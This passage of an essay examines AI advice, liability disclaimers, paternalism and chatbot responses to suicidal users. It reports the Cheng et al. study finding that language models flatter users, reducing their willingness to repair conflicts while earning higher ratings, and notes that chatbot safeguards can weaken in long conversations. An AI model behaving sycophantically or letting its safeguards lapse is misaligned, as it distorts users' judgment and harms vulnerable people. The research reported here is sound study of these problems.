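Disclaimers have helped OpenAI win at least one case. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. The court also counted the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

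But the warnings weren't the only reason. Walters also couldn't show any damage, because the journalist quickly discovered the mistake and never published it. In this case, critics were right that the warning excused the provider but wrong that the user couldn't check the answer, since the journalist did. Critics need a case in which the user had no reasonable way to check and the warning still excused the provider. Some of the refusals under Britain's voluntary code probably fit, though Which?'s examples don't show how many.

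The British figures are the only ones here that measure how often a customer's carelessness excuses a provider, and the current rate of about 2% comes from a rule meant to keep it low. There is no comparable count for chatbots, and published rulings can't supply one because many disputes are settled privately and some people never complain. A disclaimer may be most effective against people who read it and wrongly conclude they have no claim.

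On this evidence, a general warning rarely excuses a provider completely once someone pursues a claim, though it may reduce what the provider pays. Users may still bear most of the losses from bad AI advice, because bringing a claim is expensive and the cause of the harm is often hard to prove. Few people would go to a tribunal over C$650, as Moffatt did. British banks settle 82% of scam claims within five working days, and they must reimburse the customer unless they can prove a reason to refuse. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice gets nothing unless the company agrees to settle or they sue and win.

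## Whether the user's choice is a free one

Having the right to make the final decision doesn't always mean being able to exercise it. Someone who can't read Japanese can decide whether to sign a contract in Japanese, but their signature hardly shows that they chose its terms. This is a problem for defenders of advisory-only systems who accept that users bear most of the losses from bad advice, but consider this acceptable because it lets people run their own lives.

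Autonomy is self-rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides into the capacity to govern oneself and independence from manipulation by others. Many accounts also require people to act on values that are in some sense their own. Freedom, by contrast, means being able to act on one's wishes, and on some accounts this includes having enough resources and power to do so. The philosopher Joseph Raz added that an autonomous life needs an adequate range of options, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that this condition is considerably more demanding than people assume.

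As with informed consent, a user who is to choose freely whether to follow advice must understand it and not be manipulated. They also need time to think and an alternative they can afford. A bank customer with a fraudster on the phone can still press "cancel", but the fraudster has deceived her and is rushing her, so blocking her payment restricts her freedom less than it seems to.

Few people decide anything with full understanding and unlimited time, so a company could use strict conditions for a free choice to justify overruling almost everyone. The encyclopedia avoids this by distinguishing basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. If a condition isn't met, the designer should usually try to meet it, for example by adding a delay or rewriting a confusing warning. Taking over the decision makes more sense when that won't work, such as when a fraudster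 will explain away any message the bank displays.

### Overruling people for their own good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because it will make them better off. A soft paternalist would interfere only to check that the person knows what they are doing. In Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to tell him about the damage, then let him cross even if he meant to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him from crossing even after he knew about the damage.

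Paternalists also differ over whether to correct people's methods or their goals. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience, making her wear a seat belt serves her goal. If a motorcyclist cares more about the wind in his hair than about safety, making him wear a helmet overrides his goal.

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends compulsion that serves people's own goals. She argues that people are "intractably irrational" and that neither care nor introspection will fix this. They want to lose weight but overeat, and they want to avoid bankruptcy but borrow too much. Conly would let governments limit restaurant portions or forbid loans that borrowers probably can't repay. She would require such a rule to promote a long-term goal that people have, be likely to work, bring benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way to get those benefits.

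A block on scam payments fits this argument well, since hardly anyone wants to give their savings to a fraudster. The argument is harder to apply to limits on portion sizes, because a diner who orders the large fries may be failing to pursue her goal of good health, or she may have decided that tonight she cares more about the fries. A rule based on the first explanation replaces her way of weighing her goals with someone else's.

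In a review, Denbow (2014) objects that Conly blames individuals for problems that businesses helped to cause. Restaurants enlarged their portions to raise profits, and banks pushed people into bad loans. On this view, a portion limit mainly restricts restaurants and barely affects the diner's autonomy, because she can still order two portions. Denbow also warns that paternalism has tended to restrict marginalized people, whose judgment others already distrusted.

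The objection affects how to judge some AI rules. A rule against designing chatbots to keep lonely people talking, for example, restricts companies much more than users. But neither argument justifies letting AI companies overrule people as they please. Conly defends paternalism by democratic governments, whose rules get public input and expert scrutiny, but not by private individuals. An AI company falls somewhere in between, because it may have plenty of expertise but its users can't vote it out.

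### Advice that shapes the judgment

Advice can also interfere with autonomy, even though the user is free to reject it. The strongest evidence of this comes from research on AI flattery, published in *Science* in March 2026. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

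The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged against them, and read one reply. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that approved of their behaviour or one that disapproved. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the conflict.

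| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right after flattery | Less willing to repair the conflict after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

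Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five percent of those who had received disapproval from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody had to send it.

In the live chats, people rated the flattering AI's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Companies that train models on users' ratings may therefore end up rewarding flattery.

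The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with a critical one. They had no neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse about themselves. If half of it did, flattery in the live chats would have raised people's sense of being right by about half a point instead of one. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Newer models may also flatter less. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports less flattery from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

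Even so, the results count against the claim that advice leaves people's judgment alone. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their side, so users had less information to judge with. Many participants nevertheless called the flattering AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery had more influence on those who thought their adviser was objective. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its influence, much as Ibrahim and colleagues found with labels that warned of flattery.

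The effects may also build up. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people, including a study that lasted three weeks. They found that AI that flatters users changed how people approached their closest relationships.

A user who asks for an outside opinion and gets their own opinion back hasn't received what they chose. This is true even if, as a defender could argue, friends flatter too and people are entitled to choose their friends. A better adviser might ask questions that help the user think the conflict through before it takes a side, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. A payment block that a customer can see and challenge may impair her judgment less than a friendly chatbot that only gives advice.

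### Permission given in advance

A system that acts can also respect the user's autonomy if the user has told it to act. Suppose a woman who gambles too much asks her bank on Monday to refuse payments to betting sites, and to wait 48 hours before lifting the block if she changes her mind. On Friday night she wants to bet, and the bank refuses the payment. By the encyclopedia's definition this isn't paternalism, because she agreed to it.

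The objection is that on Friday she no longer agrees, and it isn't obvious why her earlier decision should win. One answer draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that people have desires about their desires. The woman wants to bet, but she also wants not to be controlled by that desire, and the block serves the second desire. According to the encyclopedia, however, a desire about a desire isn't necessarily more authentic. Her husband may have pressured her into the block so that he could control the household's money.

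A delay partly avoids having to decide which version of her is right. If the urge to bet passes within 48 hours, she will leave the block in place. If she has really changed her mind, she will still want it lifted on Sunday and can have her way. The arrangement is easier to justify if it also meets some other conditions:

- She set it up herself, without pressure, knowing what it would do.
- It covers a specific kind of payment, not whatever the bank considers unwise.
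- The delay is short compared with the harm that being stuck with the block could do.
- The bank asks her from time to time whether she still wants it.

A delay would be a mistake where the arrangement itself could become dangerous. Someone who leaves a violent partner needs to remove them as an emergency contact immediately. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which can alert a person the user chose earlier, lets users remove or replace the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw. Someone in a crisis can remove the contact too, but that seems the better risk to take because OpenAI has no reliable way to tell a user escaping an abuser from one hiding a crisis.

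### A user who talks about suicide

If a woman tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about ending her life, the company that runs it could give her a helpline number, end the conversation, alert someone she chose earlier, or alert the authorities.

The company doesn't know how much danger she is in. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has guessed that as many as 1,500 people a week talk to it about suicide and then take their own lives, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. Both figures are rough, but together they suggest about one death for every 700 people who raise the subject.

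If a detector flagged 90% of those 1,500 people and only 5% of the others, each week it would flag 1,350 people who were about to die and about 50,000 who weren't, or 37 for every one. A real detector might do worse. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on a March 2026 workshop with AI companies and clinicians, warns that risk assessments predict actual suicide and self-harm poorly. Many of the 50,000 would still need help, but the response to a flag has to be tolerable for people in less danger.

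A helpline number easily passes that test. It can connect the woman with a trained person at any hour, usually for free, and she decides whether to call and what to reveal. She gives up little privacy, though software has to scan her messages to detect when to offer the number. She may feel that the chatbot is getting rid of her, especially if it repeats the number whenever she mentions her feelings. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* claims that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress, but doesn't name the studies. Such studies would also concern people who reach a counsellor, not people who merely see a number. Partnership on AI notes that some users would rather keep talking to the AI than be passed to a human.

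Companies rely on this response more than any other. Anthropic's Claude has a separate detection system that displays a banner with helplines and a link to a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a crisis. Anthropic says that it doesn't send conversations to the helplines, that users can dismiss the banner, and that the banner won't reappear for about two hours. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude, the chatbot kept offering crisis resources even when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that ChatGPT gives local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, tells people to seek emergency help. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google directs Gemini users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a possible crisis.

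Ending the conversation would at least stop the chatbot from making things worse, which is a real concern. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in very long conversations. A chatbot that first gave a hotline number might, many messages later, answer a request it should have refused. Ending the chat reveals nothing to anyone else, but it cuts the woman off just after she has confided in the chatbot, and she may conclude that she should hide such thoughts next time. A chatbot can avoid most of this harm by refusing dangerous requests while continuing to talk. Anthropic lets Claude end some abusive conversations but has instructed it not to do so when users may be about to hurt themselves, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*. That seems sensible, though the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

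Alerting a contact could bring a suicidal user help from someone who knows her, even if she can't bring herself to ask. It intrudes on her privacy more than giving her a helpline number would, because employees may read her conversation and the contact learns that she talked about suicide. Her earlier consent makes this easier to defend. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a further protection: whenever ChatGPT flags a conversation for human review, it tells the user that it may notify her contact. The warning is honest, but it could prompt her to stop talking.

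The evidence for Trusted Contact is mostly expert opinion about the value of human connection. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" instead suggest it once a typed conversation shows signs of suicidal thoughts and serious distress. By then the user is no longer deciding in advance with a clear head, and the chance to do so was the best argument for the feature.

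Alerting the authorities might save someone who has no contact and won't call a helpline, but it is the most intrusive response. Police may arrive at her door or take her to hospital against her will, and other users may stop confiding in chatbots when they hear about it. With 37 less urgent cases for each fatal one, officers would mostly visit people who weren't about to die. The company also may not know where she is.

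In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Altman said soon afterwards that it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a minor whose parents the company couldn't reach, but the policy wasn't final. In an account published in April 2026, OpenAI committed to notifying the police about imminent and credible threats to others. For users at risk of harming themselves, it described providing crisis resources and encouraging them to seek help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

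Some philosophers argue for allowing more than a phone number. Everyone knows they could become depressed, so everyone would agree in advance to a brief intervention to find out whether depression was behind a suicidal wish and to try to treat it. But a hypothetical agreement is weaker than an actual one. People would also presumably agree only to an intervention by someone competent, and a chatbot company, unlike a doctor, can't examine the woman and has only her messages.

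For her, the best response is probably to keep talking, offer the helpline, and alert her contact if she has one and trained reviewers see serious danger. Calling emergency services without her consent would be justified only if she seemed about to act and nothing milder was likely to reach her in time. This judgment depends on uncertain benefits. Partnership on AI says companies have yet to solve the problems of measuring the outcomes that matter and understanding why a response works.

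### Who can use the advice

Even honest, well-timed advice helps some people more than others. "See a specialist this week" is useful to someone with insurance and a flexible job, but someone who would lose a day's pay and can't afford the bill may understand the advice and still be unable to follow it. This person is autonomous in the philosophers' sense, because the wish to get well is their own, but is not free on accounts that treat resources as part of freedom.

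Suppose a town replaces a debt adviser, whose help is worth £100 to each resident, with an AI system whose advice is worth £200 to anyone who acts on it. 80% of better-off residents act on the advice, but only 30% of poorer residents do, because they have less time and money to spare. The average benefit becomes £160 for better-off residents and £60 for poorer ones. If the groups are the same size, the overall average rises from £100 to £110, even though poorer residents are on average £40 worse off than before.

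Information doesn't always help better-off people more. Payday borrowers without a college education responded more strongly to clearer prices, and Chile's food law cut calories by similar amounts in richer and poorer households. Much seems to depend on how much it costs to act on the information. A shopper can switch to a different cereal for about the same price, but a cardholder who can afford only the minimum payment can't follow advice to pay more.

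Knowledge helps people check facts. People without it may also receive worse answers, for example when models leave out key details for users who write in plain language. Knowledge may protect people less against flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of flattery persisted after they accounted for demographics and familiarity with AI. The loneliest users may have nobody to name as a contact for alerts, so alerts may not protect them.

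These differences are a reason to prefer protection that works without effort from the user. Giving it only to people a company judges incapable would repeat the pattern Denbow describes, and the company would often judge wrongly. A bank could instead turn on scam blocking for all its customers and let them switch it off after a delay. Customers with the time and knowledge to manage without it would lose little, and the others wouldn't have to find the setting or prove they needed it.
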